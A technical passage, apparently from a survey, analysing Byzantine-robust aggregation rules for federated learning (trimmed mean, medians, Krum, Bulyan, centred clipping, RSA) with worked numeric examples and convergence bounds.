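The lower bound on $\kappa$ rises with $\hat{f}$, the number of Byzantine clients a rule is meant to withstand, even if the true number $f$ stays the same. For example, a rule that can withstand 20 Byzantine clients out of 100 has a $\kappa$ of at least 0.25 even when all 100 are honest.

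When the server samples clients, it must set $\hat{f}$ above the number of Byzantine clients in a typical round. Allouah and colleagues (2024) derive a sample size that keeps this number within $\hat{f}$ in every round with a chosen probability. Suppose a tenth of a large population is Byzantine and training runs for 1,000 rounds. By their formula, if the server samples 80 clients per round and sets $\hat{f} = 24$, the limit holds in every round with 99% probability. A typical round has only about eight Byzantine clients. With $\hat{f} = 24$ and $f = 8$, the lower bound on $\kappa$ is 0.5, whereas a server that knew the true number could aim for 0.125.

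### The error that heterogeneity leaves

A bound on one round's error matters because it leads to a bound on training. In the simplest setting, every honest client sends its exact gradient in every round. Suppose the spread of the honest gradients never exceeds $G^2$, which is the heterogeneity condition from earlier with $B = 0$. With an $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule and a suitable step size, Allouah and colleagues show that after $T$ rounds the server can pick a model $\hat{w}$ with

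$$\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat{w})\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4 \beta \Delta}{T}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradients change with the parameters, and $\Delta$ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. More rounds shrink the last term but not $4\kappa G^2$.

Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the model has one parameter $w$, and that $n - f$ clients report the loss $w^2/2$ while the other $f$ report $(w-1)^2/2$. If the smaller group is Byzantine, the best model is $w = 0$. If $f$ members of the larger group are Byzantine instead, the best model is $w = f/(n-f)$. The server receives the same information either way, so in one of the two cases its model is wrong by at least half the distance between these points. For these losses the gradient equals the distance from the best model, which gives a squared gradient of at least

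$$\frac{f^2}{4(n-f)^2} = \frac{f}{4(n-2f)}\,G^2,$$

with $G^2$ taken as the spread in the second case. Better aggregation can't remove this error, because the information that would settle the matter never reaches the server.

Researchers call a rule optimal if its error grows in proportion to $(f/n)\,G^2$, as this minimum does when $f/n$ is small. This definition ignores constant factors, so the upper bound on an optimal rule's error can be far above the minimum. For the trimmed mean with $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, the upper bound is $10.7\,G^2$, which is 128 times the minimum of $0.083\,G^2$ derived here.

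The minimum disappears if $G = 0$, which can happen even when clients hold different data. If one model fits every client's data perfectly, all the honest gradients are zero at that model. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum if heterogeneity is mild enough.

Noise from small batches causes a further error. Karimireddy and colleagues show that an attacker can hide a small push inside this noise in every round. If the server ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds, the pushes accumulate, and on some problems the error never falls below a level proportional to the Byzantine share times the noise variance. This happens even with identically distributed data. Unlike heterogeneity, noise yields to more computation. In the 2024 analysis by Allouah and colleagues, the lasting error is proportional to

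$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + G^2\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of sampled clients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $K$ is the number of local training steps. More local steps shrink the noise term and leave $G^2$ as it was.

### Mixing, bucketing and clipping

The server can't change how much honest clients disagree, but it can process their updates so that they differ less before it applies a rule, a step called pre-aggregation. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with four such methods: nearest-neighbour mixing, bucketing, clipping with a fixed threshold, and clipping with an adaptive threshold.

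Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the five-client example, the four updates closest to any honest update are the honest ones, so the updates from clients 1 to 4 all become (1.0, 1.0). Client 5's update becomes the average of itself and three honest ones, (2.3, −0.275). The spread of the honest updates is now zero, so any $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule must return exactly (1.0, 1.0).

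A subtler attacker could place its update among the honest ones and shift their averages. Allouah and colleagues bound both effects together. The spread after mixing, plus the squared shift of the honest mean, is at most $8f/(n-f)$ times the original spread. It follows that a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1).$$

With one Byzantine client in 100, the theorem lowers the bound for Krum from 6.06 to 0.57. With ten in 100, the bound rises slightly, from 6.75 to 6.89, and in the five-client case it rises from 8 to 18. The theorem therefore improves on Krum's own bound only when fewer than about a tenth of the clients are Byzantine. It never improves the bound for the trimmed mean.

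Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing method shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$ and passes the group averages to the aggregation rule. This divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by $s$, but one Byzantine client can corrupt its group's average, so the Byzantine share can grow by a factor of up to $s$. With ten Byzantine clients among 100, groups of four give 25 averages, of which up to ten may be corrupted. With groups of five, half of the 20 averages could be corrupted, which is too many for any rule. With a suitable group size, Krum and both medians satisfy the agnostic definition. The spread falls only on average over shuffles, so a particular shuffle may not reduce it.

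Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST handwritten digits, with very heterogeneous data and four Byzantine clients among 17. The table shows each rule's test accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Averaging without attackers reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
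| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Without mixing, Krum did no better than random guessing among ten digits. Mixing raised the worst result for every rule, but under one attack it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. Each figure is the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which makes all the methods look better.

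The theory doesn't predict these gains. With 4 Byzantine clients among 17, mixing raises the proven bound for Krum from 8.7 to 23.8, but accuracy improved greatly. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis could explain the improvement they saw with the trimmed mean. Until someone provides one, a proven $\kappa$ is a poor guide to which combination will work best.

Clipping shortens any update longer than a threshold. A fixed threshold can break the guarantee. If every honest client sends (3, 0) and the threshold is 1, the spread is zero but the output can't be longer than 1, so no $\kappa$ is large enough. Adaptive clipping sets the threshold from the updates themselves. In the five-client example, the server might shorten the longest update to the length of the second-longest, 1.49, which reduces even the plain mean's error from 1.41 to 0.37. Clipping never increases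 the spread of the honest updates, but it can move their mean by shortening some of them. It lowers the error only if the reduction in spread outweighs this shift.

### Which rules the definitions cover

All these definitions describe a function that takes one round's updates and returns one vector. Statistical rules and most decomposition-based rules have this form, though each rule needs its own proof. DnC examines only a random selection of parameters, and Zuo and colleagues object that an attacker can hide changes in the parameters DnC leaves out. A bound for such a rule can hold on average or with high probability, but not for every selection, so DnC needs a weaker version of the guarantee.

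The definition of $(f, \kappa)$-robustness doesn't fit regularisation-based rules such as RSA. It requires the output to equal the honest clients' vector when they all send the same one, but RSA's server uses a penalty instead of estimating the honest mean. A guarantee for RSA therefore has to come from a convergence proof for the whole training process. The existing proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Neural network losses rarely meet this condition.

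The definitions also don't capture what a server gains from memory or from reference data, which can help it withstand a Byzantine majority. A rule with memory can return different outputs for the same updates, depending on what each client sent before.

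## Statistical rules: medians, trimmed means and distance-based selection

Statistical rules estimate the centre of the updates either one parameter at a time or by comparing whole updates. The choice affects how much information from honest clients a rule discards and whether the server must see each client's update.

### One parameter at a time

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With the five clients from earlier and $f = 1$, the calculation is short:

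| Parameter | Sorted values | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 6.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 / 3 = 1.07 |
| Second | −4.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 / 3 = 0.97 |

The trimmed mean drops client 5's values, but it also drops an honest value at the other end, so (1.07, 0.97) is still shifted slightly towards client 5.

Both rules work for any $f < n/2$. The median always lies between two honest values because fewer than half the values are Byzantine. The trimmed mean likewise keeps only values within the honest range. A Byzantine value above every honest one could survive only if the server dropped $f$ larger values, which would also have to be Byzantine, but there are at most $f$ Byzantine values in total.

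Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate a model can become when the server trains it with these rules. They assume that each client holds $N$ examples from one common distribution and that an honest client sends the gradient of its loss on all of them. Let $\delta$ be the Byzantine fraction. For strongly convex losses, no algorithm can get the error in the model's parameters below the order of

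$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}.$$

The first term is the error added by Byzantine clients. One honest client's gradient is typically off by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so an attacker can hide a shift of that size. The second term is the ordinary sampling error from $nN$ examples.

The trimmed mean reaches this limit, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The median has an extra error of order $1/N$, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and averaging over a client's $N$ examples reduces the skew in its gradient but does not remove it. For 20 hospitals with 10,000 records each, the sampling error is about 0.0022 and the extra term is 0.0001. For 10,000 phones with 100 examples each, the sampling error is 0.001 and the extra term is 0.01, so bias accounts for most of the median's error even without an attack.

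The median result assumes that the gradient has bounded variance and that each of its coordinates has bounded skewness, while the trimmed mean result assumes noise tails that decay at least exponentially. The rates above omit the dependence on the number of parameters $d$, which Yin and colleagues say may not be optimal.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the variance in every direction is at most $\sigma^2$. Under this assumption, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can both err by an amount of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, while the best estimators err by $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$. With a million parameters, the difference is a factor of 1,000. An attacker can bias every parameter a little, and a rule that treats parameters separately doesn't detect that these small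 biases add up to a large one. The robustness coefficient κ doesn't depend on $d$ only because it measures the error relative to the total spread of the updates, which itself grows with the number of parameters.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) still uses the median and trimmed mean because they are simple and fast, and they work well with few parameters.

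Working by parameter can also produce a vector that no client sent. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each update raises the three parameters by 1 in total, but the median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves them unchanged. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end gives the same result. No weighted average of the updates could do so, because its entries would also sum to 1.

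### The geometric median

The median of a list of numbers is the number with the smallest total distance to all of them, a property that regularisation-based rules also exploit. The geometric median extends this to vectors. It is the point $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \,\|z - x_i\|,$$

where $a_i$ is client $i$'s weight, usually its share of the training examples.

The plain mean minimises the sum of *squared* distances, so a client pulls harder on it the further away its update lies. The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so each client pulls with a force equal to its weight at any distance. Client 5 in the example could send (600, −400) instead of (6, −4) and its pull would be equally strong. The exact geometric median of the five updates is (1.0, 1.0), which is client 1's own update. The pulls of the other four clients partly cancel there, leaving a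 net force of 0.52, which is too weak to overcome client 1's force of 1 and move the median.

No closed formula gives the geometric median. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, approximate it in their rule RFA with a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, a classical method that replaces the problem with a series of weighted averages. From a current guess $z$, one pass computes

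$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\max(\nu, \|z - x_i\|)}, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i b_i x_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

Distant updates get less weight. The small constant $\nu$, which Pillutla and colleagues set to $10^{-6}$, prevents division by zero if the guess lands on an update. With equal $a_i$ and the plain mean as the first guess, the example develops like this:

| Pass | Guess | Client 5's share of the weight |
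|---|---|---|
| Start | (2.00, 0.00) | 20% |
| 1 | (1.31, 0.69) | 5.8% |
| 2 | (1.14, 0.86) | 1.2% |
| 3 | (1.11, 0.89) | 0.6% |

Three passes remove about 90% of the error. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes gave a good solution and used three in their experiments. Their theory predicts slower convergence when the geometric median coincides with one of the updates, as it does here.

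The rule tolerates corrupted clients with up to half the total *weight*, so a client that overstates how much data it holds uses up more of that allowance. Its error also grows long before the limit. If corrupted clients have a share $\theta$ of the weight, the distance from the exact geometric median to any reference point is at most

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1 - 2\theta}$$

times the distance from that point to the furthest honest update. The factor is 2.7 at 20% and 11 at 45%.

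Pillutla and colleagues prove convergence only for least-squares problems with identically distributed data. Their proof must allow for rounds in which the server happens to sample many corrupted clients. In their example, where a quarter of the clients are corrupt and training runs for 3.3 million rounds, the server needs to sample about 700 clients per round for training to converge with 99% probability.

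### Krum's nearest neighbours

Blanchard and colleagues instead looked for a rule that selects one of the updates it receives. They show that the obvious choice, the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, tolerates only one Byzantine client, because two can cooperate. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0, one Byzantine client sends 1,000, and the other sends 111, which is about the mean of all ten values. The client that sends 1,000 gives up its own chance of being selected to move the mean towards its partner's value. The sum of squared distances is about 1,012,000 for an honest 0 and about 889,000 for 111, so the server selects 111.

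Minimum diameter averaging, which González and colleagues include in their ByzFL library, examines every subset of $n - f$ updates and averages the one with the smallest diameter. It resists the collusion above, but the number of subsets grows rapidly, reaching about 17 trillion with 100 clients and $f = 10$.

Krum combines the two ideas. It scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest score. In the five-client example, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The table gives the scores and the squared distances between the clients' updates.

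| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.00 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.08 | – | 0.25 | 0.13 | 46.08 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | – | 0.04 | 53.05 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 | – | 51.01 | **0.05** |
| 5 | 50.00 | 46.08 | 53.05 | 51.01 | – | 96.08 |

Client 4 wins, and the server applies its update, (1.0, 1.1).

The proof depends on the number of neighbours. An honest update has $f + 1$ non-neighbours. Since only $f$ clients are Byzantine, at least one of these non-neighbours is honest, and it lies at least as far away as any neighbour. So no distance in an honest client's score exceeds the distance between some pair of honest updates, even if several of the neighbours are Byzantine. A Byzantine update can still be selected, but only if its score is at least as low as every honest one. As long as $2f + 2 < n$, at least one of its neighbours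 is honest, so it must lie near honest updates.

In later work, Allouah and colleagues ignore the $f$ furthest updates, where the original Krum ignores $f + 1$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* makes the same change to raise the tolerance from $f < (n-2)/2$ to $f < n/2$. This can change the result. With three neighbours instead of two, client 1 scores 0.14 and client 4 scores 0.18, so the modified Krum returns (1.0, 1.0). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the modified count and describe it as equivalent to the original, which the example contradicts. Anyone comparing published results for Krum should check which version each paper used.

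### What Krum throws away, and Multi-Krum

Krum always outputs an update that some client sent, so it can't produce a vector that no client sent, like the coordinate-wise median's (0, 0, 0). But the server discards all the other updates. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, averaging the 90 honest updates would reduce the noise variance to 1/90 of a single update's. Krum picks a fairly central update, so it does somewhat better than a random choice, but it loses most of the benefit of having 90 honest clients.

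Multi-Krum computes the same scores and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest ones. In the example, with $m = 2$ it averages clients 4 and 1 and returns (1.0, 1.05). With $m = 4$ it averages all the honest clients and returns exactly (1.0, 1.0).

Bareilles and colleagues list many papers in which practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, including experiments where it was more robust and faster to train than Krum. Their claim to give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust is a little strong, because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already bounded the error of its modified Multi-Krum by the largest distance between two honest updates. That bound implies a finite κ, but with a factor of $2(n - f)$. Bareilles and colleagues' 2026 proof gives a much better κ directly.

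The proof's upper bound on κ can also guide the choice of $m$. When Byzantine clients are rare, the bound stays at Krum's level until $m$ reaches about 17% of the clients, then falls to its minimum at $m = n - f$. For 100 clients with ten Byzantine, κ lies between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m = 90$, and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. These ranges overlap, so the theory favours Multi-Krum but does not prove that its worst case is better.

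### Bulyan

In models with many parameters, distance-based selection can miss a large change to a single parameter. Krum adds up the squared differences over all parameters, so it can't distinguish a large change in one from tiny changes in all. If two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An update could therefore differ from an honest one by nearly 10 in a single parameter, match it in all the others, and be no further away than another honest update.

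Bulyan adds a second stage to deal with this. The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the selected update from the pool to a shortlist. Then, for each parameter, it averages the shortlisted values closest to their median. This excludes extreme values in single parameters that may get through the first stage.

Descriptions of Bulyan differ on how many updates it shortlists and how many values it averages. According to *FedGraM*, the shortlist has $n - 2f$ updates and the server averages $n - 4f$ values per parameter. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives $n - 2f - 2$ and $n - 4f - 2$. The smaller numbers fit the original Krum better, because Krum needs at least $2f + 3$ updates. The pool shrinks by one update after each run, so it reaches this minimum on run $n - 2f - 2$. A shortlist of $n - 2f$ would take two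 more runs, on pools smaller than those covered by Blanchard and colleagues' proofs.

Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f + 3$ so that its shortlist has at least $2f + 1$ members and an honest majority. This condition limits Byzantine clients to less than 25% of the total, although Shi and colleagues list the limit as less than 50%.

Bulyan therefore needs at least seven clients to tolerate one Byzantine client, and the example has five. Adding two honest clients with updates (0.9, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1) leaves the honest mean at (1.0, 1.0). Three runs of Krum shortlist (1.0, 1.0), (1.0, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9), in that order. Since $n - 4f - 2 = 1$, the second stage keeps only the median of each parameter, and the server gets (1.0, 1.0). At this minimum size, Bulyan uses only one of the seven values for each parameter. It discards a smaller share with 100 clients and $f = 10$, where it shortlists 78 updates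 and averages 58 values per parameter.

### Deviations inside the honest spread

All the rules above are good at ignoring updates that stand out, but a careful attacker sends updates that blend in. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that coordinate-wise rules check for abnormal values in single parameters, and distance-based rules rely on honest clients clustering together. Byzantine clients who coordinate a modest shift can pass both tests.

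Bareilles and colleagues use a construction with ten clients and one parameter to show how badly selection can go wrong. Six honest clients send 0, two honest clients send −1, and two Byzantine clients send 0.99. Multi-Krum with $m = 8$ has to drop two updates. The Byzantine updates are slightly closer to the majority than the honest updates at −1, so they score better and the rule drops the honest pair. The output is about +0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25.

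| Rule | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, $m = 8$ | 0.248 | 0.498 |
| Krum, median or trimmed mean | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Plain mean | −0.002 | 0.248 |

Multi-Krum does twice as badly here as the plain mean, which has no protection against attackers. It accepts the attackers' updates and discards the honest updates that would have offset them. The other robust rules don't do this, but here they do no better than the plain mean.

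The guarantees limit the error only in proportion to the spread of the honest updates, so attackers can still shift the aggregate with pushes small enough to hide in that spread. The shift may not matter in one round, but the attackers can push in the same direction again in the next. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians use only the current round's updates, so they are all subject to the lasting error this causes, and a better estimate of a single round's centre will not remove it.

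### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed two changes in their work on learning from history, a new rule and a way of giving clients a memory. The rule, centred clipping, starts from a guess $v$ of the centre, by default the aggregate from the previous round. It computes how far each update lies from $v$, shortens any difference longer than a radius $\tau$ to length $\tau$, and moves $v$ by the average of the results:

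$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

One client can move the aggregate by at most $\tau/n$. Suppose that in the five-client example the previous aggregate was (0.9, 0.9) and $\tau = 0.5$. The honest clients' differences are all shorter than 0.5, so the rule leaves them unchanged. It shortens client 5's difference from 7.1 to 0.5. The new aggregate is (1.05, 0.91), about 0.10 from the honest mean.

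The result after one step depends on the starting point. From (0, 0), one step reaches only (0.36, 0.23), because the rule now shortens the honest differences as well. With more steps, the result converges to (1.09, 0.91) from either start.

At the point where centred clipping converges, the clipped differences sum to zero, so that point minimises a Huber loss, which is quadratic for distances up to $\tau$ and linear beyond. RFA's smoothed problem has the same form, with the tiny $\nu$ in place of $\tau$. Centred clipping and the geometric median therefore belong to one family, in which a radius near zero gives the geometric median and a radius larger than every distance gives the plain mean. This is why centred clipping counts as a statistical rule, even though it neither sorts nor selects updates.

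A moderate radius lets unusual honest clients keep some influence. Karimireddy and colleagues ran another MNIST test without attackers, in which 16 clients drew from the same data, one image at a time. Half the images showed the most common digit, a quarter the next, and so on. Gradients from the same digit are much closer together than gradients from different digits, so Krum and the two medians always followed the common digits. Their accuracy levelled off at 75%, the share of images showing the two most common digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not level off there. Karimireddy and colleagues add that medians and Krum may be adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to a bell curve.

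The proof for centred clipping is weaker than the idea. It covers at most 10% Byzantine clients, half as many as the example has. After $l$ steps, it bounds the expected squared error by

$$3\,(9.7\delta)^l\, E_0 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2,$$

where $E_0$ is the expected squared error of the starting guess and $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates. At $\delta = 0.1$ the second term is $400\rho^2$, which is far worse than simply picking an honest client at random. Karimireddy and colleagues say they made no attempt to optimise the constants. The theorem shows that the error shrinks with the Byzantine share, as it should, but says little about its size. The radius also has to suit the honest spread, which the server doesn't know. In their experiments, though, accuracy changed little over a wide range of radii.

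### Client momentum

To stop small pushes from accumulating, each honest client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. With $g_i$ for its new gradient, client $i$ updates its momentum $u_i$ as

$$u_i \leftarrow (1 - \beta)\, g_i + \beta\, u_i,$$

and the server aggregates the $u_i$ with any rule that meets the robustness definition. With $\beta = 0.9$, the average reaches back about ten rounds, and the variance of the honest clients' noise falls by a factor of about ten. A consistent push doesn't shrink in this way. It was hidden because it was small compared with the noise, and with less noise it becomes visible to the aggregation rule.

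Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this removes the lasting error caused by noise if clients have identically distributed data. Over $T$ rounds, the average squared gradient falls roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of one gradient. It goes to zero with enough training. Byzantine clients still slow things down. With ten among 100, the bracket is 0.11, against 0.01 with none, so training takes about eleven times as many rounds, constants aside.

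The argument holds only if the same clients are Byzantine in every round. If the attacker could switch to different clients each round, a client's history would carry no information. The method also suits a fixed group of hospitals better than a large population of phones, where a given phone may take part once in several hundred rounds and its running average would be badly out of date.

### Rules that can run on encrypted sums

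Most of these rules need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. RFA does not, because each pass is a weighted average. The server sends its current estimate $z$ to the clients, and each client computes a weight $b_i$ from the distance between $z$ and its update $x_i$. The server then needs only the totals $\sum b_i x_i$ and $\sum b_i$, and divides the first by the second without learning any client's update or weight. Three passes require three times the communication of plain averaging.

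Krum can't run if the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. It scores each update by its distance to other clients' updates, which neither client in a pair can compute alone and which can't be recovered from the sum. The coordinate-wise rules have a similar problem because they depend on the order of the individual values, which the sum doesn't show. Cryptographic protocols can compute such functions in principle, but Pillutla and colleagues note that these protocols are most efficient for linear functions and that it is unclear whether non-linear rules could run efficiently enough.

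The table compares the rules for a round of 100 clients with equal weights. The time is the order of the total computation for $d$ parameters.

| Rule | Largest $f$ | Time | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 49 | $nd \log n$ | The order of the values |
| Trimmed mean | 49 | $nd \log n$ | The order of the values |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 49 | $nd$ per pass | Weighted sums |
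| Krum and Multi-Krum | 48, or 49 if modified | $n^2(d + \log n)$ | Distances between clients |
| Bulyan | 24 | $n^2 d$ | Distances and order |
| Centred clipping | 10, by the existing proof | $nd$ per step | Sums of clipped differences |

To preserve privacy, RFA assumes a weaker threat model. A corrupted client may send any update, but it must compute its weight correctly and keep its update the same across passes. In the example, client 5 should report a weight of 0.18 in the first pass. If it reported 100, the server would get (5.86, −3.86), which is almost exactly client 5's update.

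Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that no rule built only from secure averages can withstand fully Byzantine clients. The server receives only averages, and one client can set an average to any value. RFA with secure aggregation therefore isn't strictly Byzantine-robust, although the geometric median is when the server computes it from updates it can see.

Karimireddy and colleagues also call centred clipping compatible with secure aggregation, because a single step is a sum. The same caveat should apply, since clients would have to do the clipping on their own devices before encryption, and a Byzantine client could skip it. Under secure aggregation, both rules still help against faulty sensors or poisoned data. To defend against clients who lie within the protocol, the server also needs a way to verify their computation, and Pillutla and colleagues suggest secure hardware.

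## Regularisation-based rules

RSA, the standard regularisation-based rule, changes the objectives that both the clients and the server minimise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) designed it for clients with heterogeneous data.

### The objective and the two steps

Ideally, the server would minimise the honest clients' total loss plus a regulariser $f_0$ of its own, such as a small charge for large parameters. One can rewrite this problem by giving each honest client its own copy of the model, $w_i$, and requiring every copy to equal the server's model, $w_0$. RSA drops the requirement and charges for disagreement instead:

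$$\min_{w_0,\,\{w_i\}} \; f_0(w_0) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \Big( L_i(w_i) + \lambda\, \|w_i - w_0\|_1 \Big).$$

The $\ell_1$ norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all parameters, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreeing. In each round:

1. The server sends out $w_0$, and each client sends its current model to the server. An honest client sends $w_i$, while a Byzantine client sends anything. Write $z_i$ for what arrives.
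2. Each honest client computes a gradient $g_i$ on a small batch, at its own model, and takes the step $w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\big(g_i + \lambda\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i - w_0)\big)$.
3. The server takes the step $w_0 \leftarrow w_0 - \eta\,\big(\nabla f_0(w_0) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(w_0 - z_i)\big)$.

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the sign function returns +1 or −1 for each parameter. Each client keeps its own model from round to round, whereas a FedAvg client restarts from the shared model. RSA therefore works best with a fixed group of clients, as does client momentum.

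### Bounded and unbounded penalties

The protection comes from the server's step. Suppose the five example vectors are client models and the server's model is at (0, 0). The table shows the total pull on the server, before multiplying by $\lambda$, for three penalties.

| Penalty on the gap | One client's pull | Total pull | If client 5 sends (600, −400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared length | The gap itself | (10, 0) | (604, −396) |
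| $\ell_1$ norm | The sign of each entry | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Unsquared length ($\ell_2$ norm) | A vector of length 1 | (3.6, 2.3) | (3.6, 2.3) |

The four honest clients have a combined pull of (4, 4) under each of the first two penalties. Client 5 adds (6, −4) to that pull under the first penalty but only (1, −1) under the second.

The difference comes from the slope of the penalty. The slope of $\frac{1}{2}u^2$ is $u$, which grows without limit, while the slope of $|u|$ has magnitude 1 for any nonzero $u$. With the $\ell_1$ penalty, a client can therefore contribute at most $\lambda$ in magnitude to the gradient for each parameter. With the unsquared $\ell_2$ norm, $\lambda$ limits the norm of the client's whole gradient contribution.

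FedProx uses the squared penalty, so its term wouldn't stop an attacker even if the server applied it too. *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) uses the squared penalty for a different purpose, adding it to each client's loss so that models can adapt to local data without drifting too far from the shared one.

A bounded pull has a drawback, because the sign function ignores how small a distance is as well as how large. Client 5 could send (0.001, −0.001) and pull the server exactly as hard as with (6, −4), but its model would not look suspicious. *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2021) criticises RSA for this, arguing that slightly altered messages can bias training considerably. It keeps RSA's objective but solves it with a different method, which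 relies on the penalty being a sum of one term per client.

### Choosing the penalty weight

If $\lambda$ is too small, each client mostly follows its own data and the shared model learns little from the clients. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that when $\lambda$ is above a threshold $\lambda_0$, all the honest models at the optimum equal $w^*$, the minimiser of the original objective. For the $\ell_1$ penalty, $\lambda_0$ is the largest absolute value of any entry in any honest client's gradient at $w^*$.

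At $w^*$, the gradient of a client with unusual data still pulls its model towards one that fits its own data. The penalty can keep the client's model at $w^*$ only if it offsets this gradient in every parameter, and it can offset at most $\lambda$ in each.

The threshold thus measures heterogeneity. It is low if the honest clients have similar data and high if even one of them has very different data. RSA does not assume identically distributed data, but more heterogeneous data require a larger $\lambda$, which also increases the Byzantine clients' influence.

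### The convergence result and its error floor

The proof assumes that every honest client's loss and $f_0$ are strongly convex, that their gradients change smoothly, and that the noise in the gradients has bounded variance. With a step size that shrinks as $\bar{\alpha}/k$, the expected squared distance between the models in round $k$ and the optimum of the penalised problem is eventually at most

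$$\frac{\Delta_1}{k} + \bar{\alpha}\,\frac{\lambda^2 f^2 d}{\epsilon},$$

where $\Delta_1$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\epsilon$ is a positive number smaller than a limit set by the curvature of $f_0$. The first term vanishes at the same rate as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent without attackers. The second is the error floor. It grows with the square of the number of Byzantine clients, and larger batches don't lower it. If $\lambda$ is below $\lambda_0$, the penalised optimum also differs from $w^*$, which adds a bias.

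The theorem doesn't require an honest majority, which explains why Shi and colleagues list no limit on the number of attackers. The server's own regulariser makes this possible. In their experiments, Li, Xu and colleagues used $f_0 = 0.005\,\|w_0\|^2$, which pulls each parameter towards zero with a force of 0.01 times its value. With $\lambda = 0.07$, if Byzantine workers outnumber honest ones by one, they can drag a parameter no further than 0.07 / 0.01 = 7, though the model could still be useless.

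The floor is also too high to be informative. The experiments use a step size that shrinks more slowly. A companion theorem for that step size guarantees that the objective exceeds its minimum by at most a vanishing term plus a floor of $\lambda^2 f^2 d / 2\epsilon$. In a test with eight Byzantine clients, $\lambda = 0.07$ and a linear classifier with 7,840 weights, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.01. The floor therefore exceeds 120,000, whereas a model with all its weights at zero would have a total loss of about 28 over the 12 honest clients. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this test, because the clients' losses are convex but not strongly convex.

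### The experiments of 2018

Li, Xu and colleagues trained that classifier on MNIST with 20 clients, of which zero, four or eight were Byzantine. They compared RSA with Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. These baselines did not use client momentum or pre-aggregation, which were introduced later.

When all clients drew from the same data, RSA had no clear lead:

- Without attackers, RSA and the geometric median came close to plain averaging, and both did much better than Krum and the coordinate-wise median.
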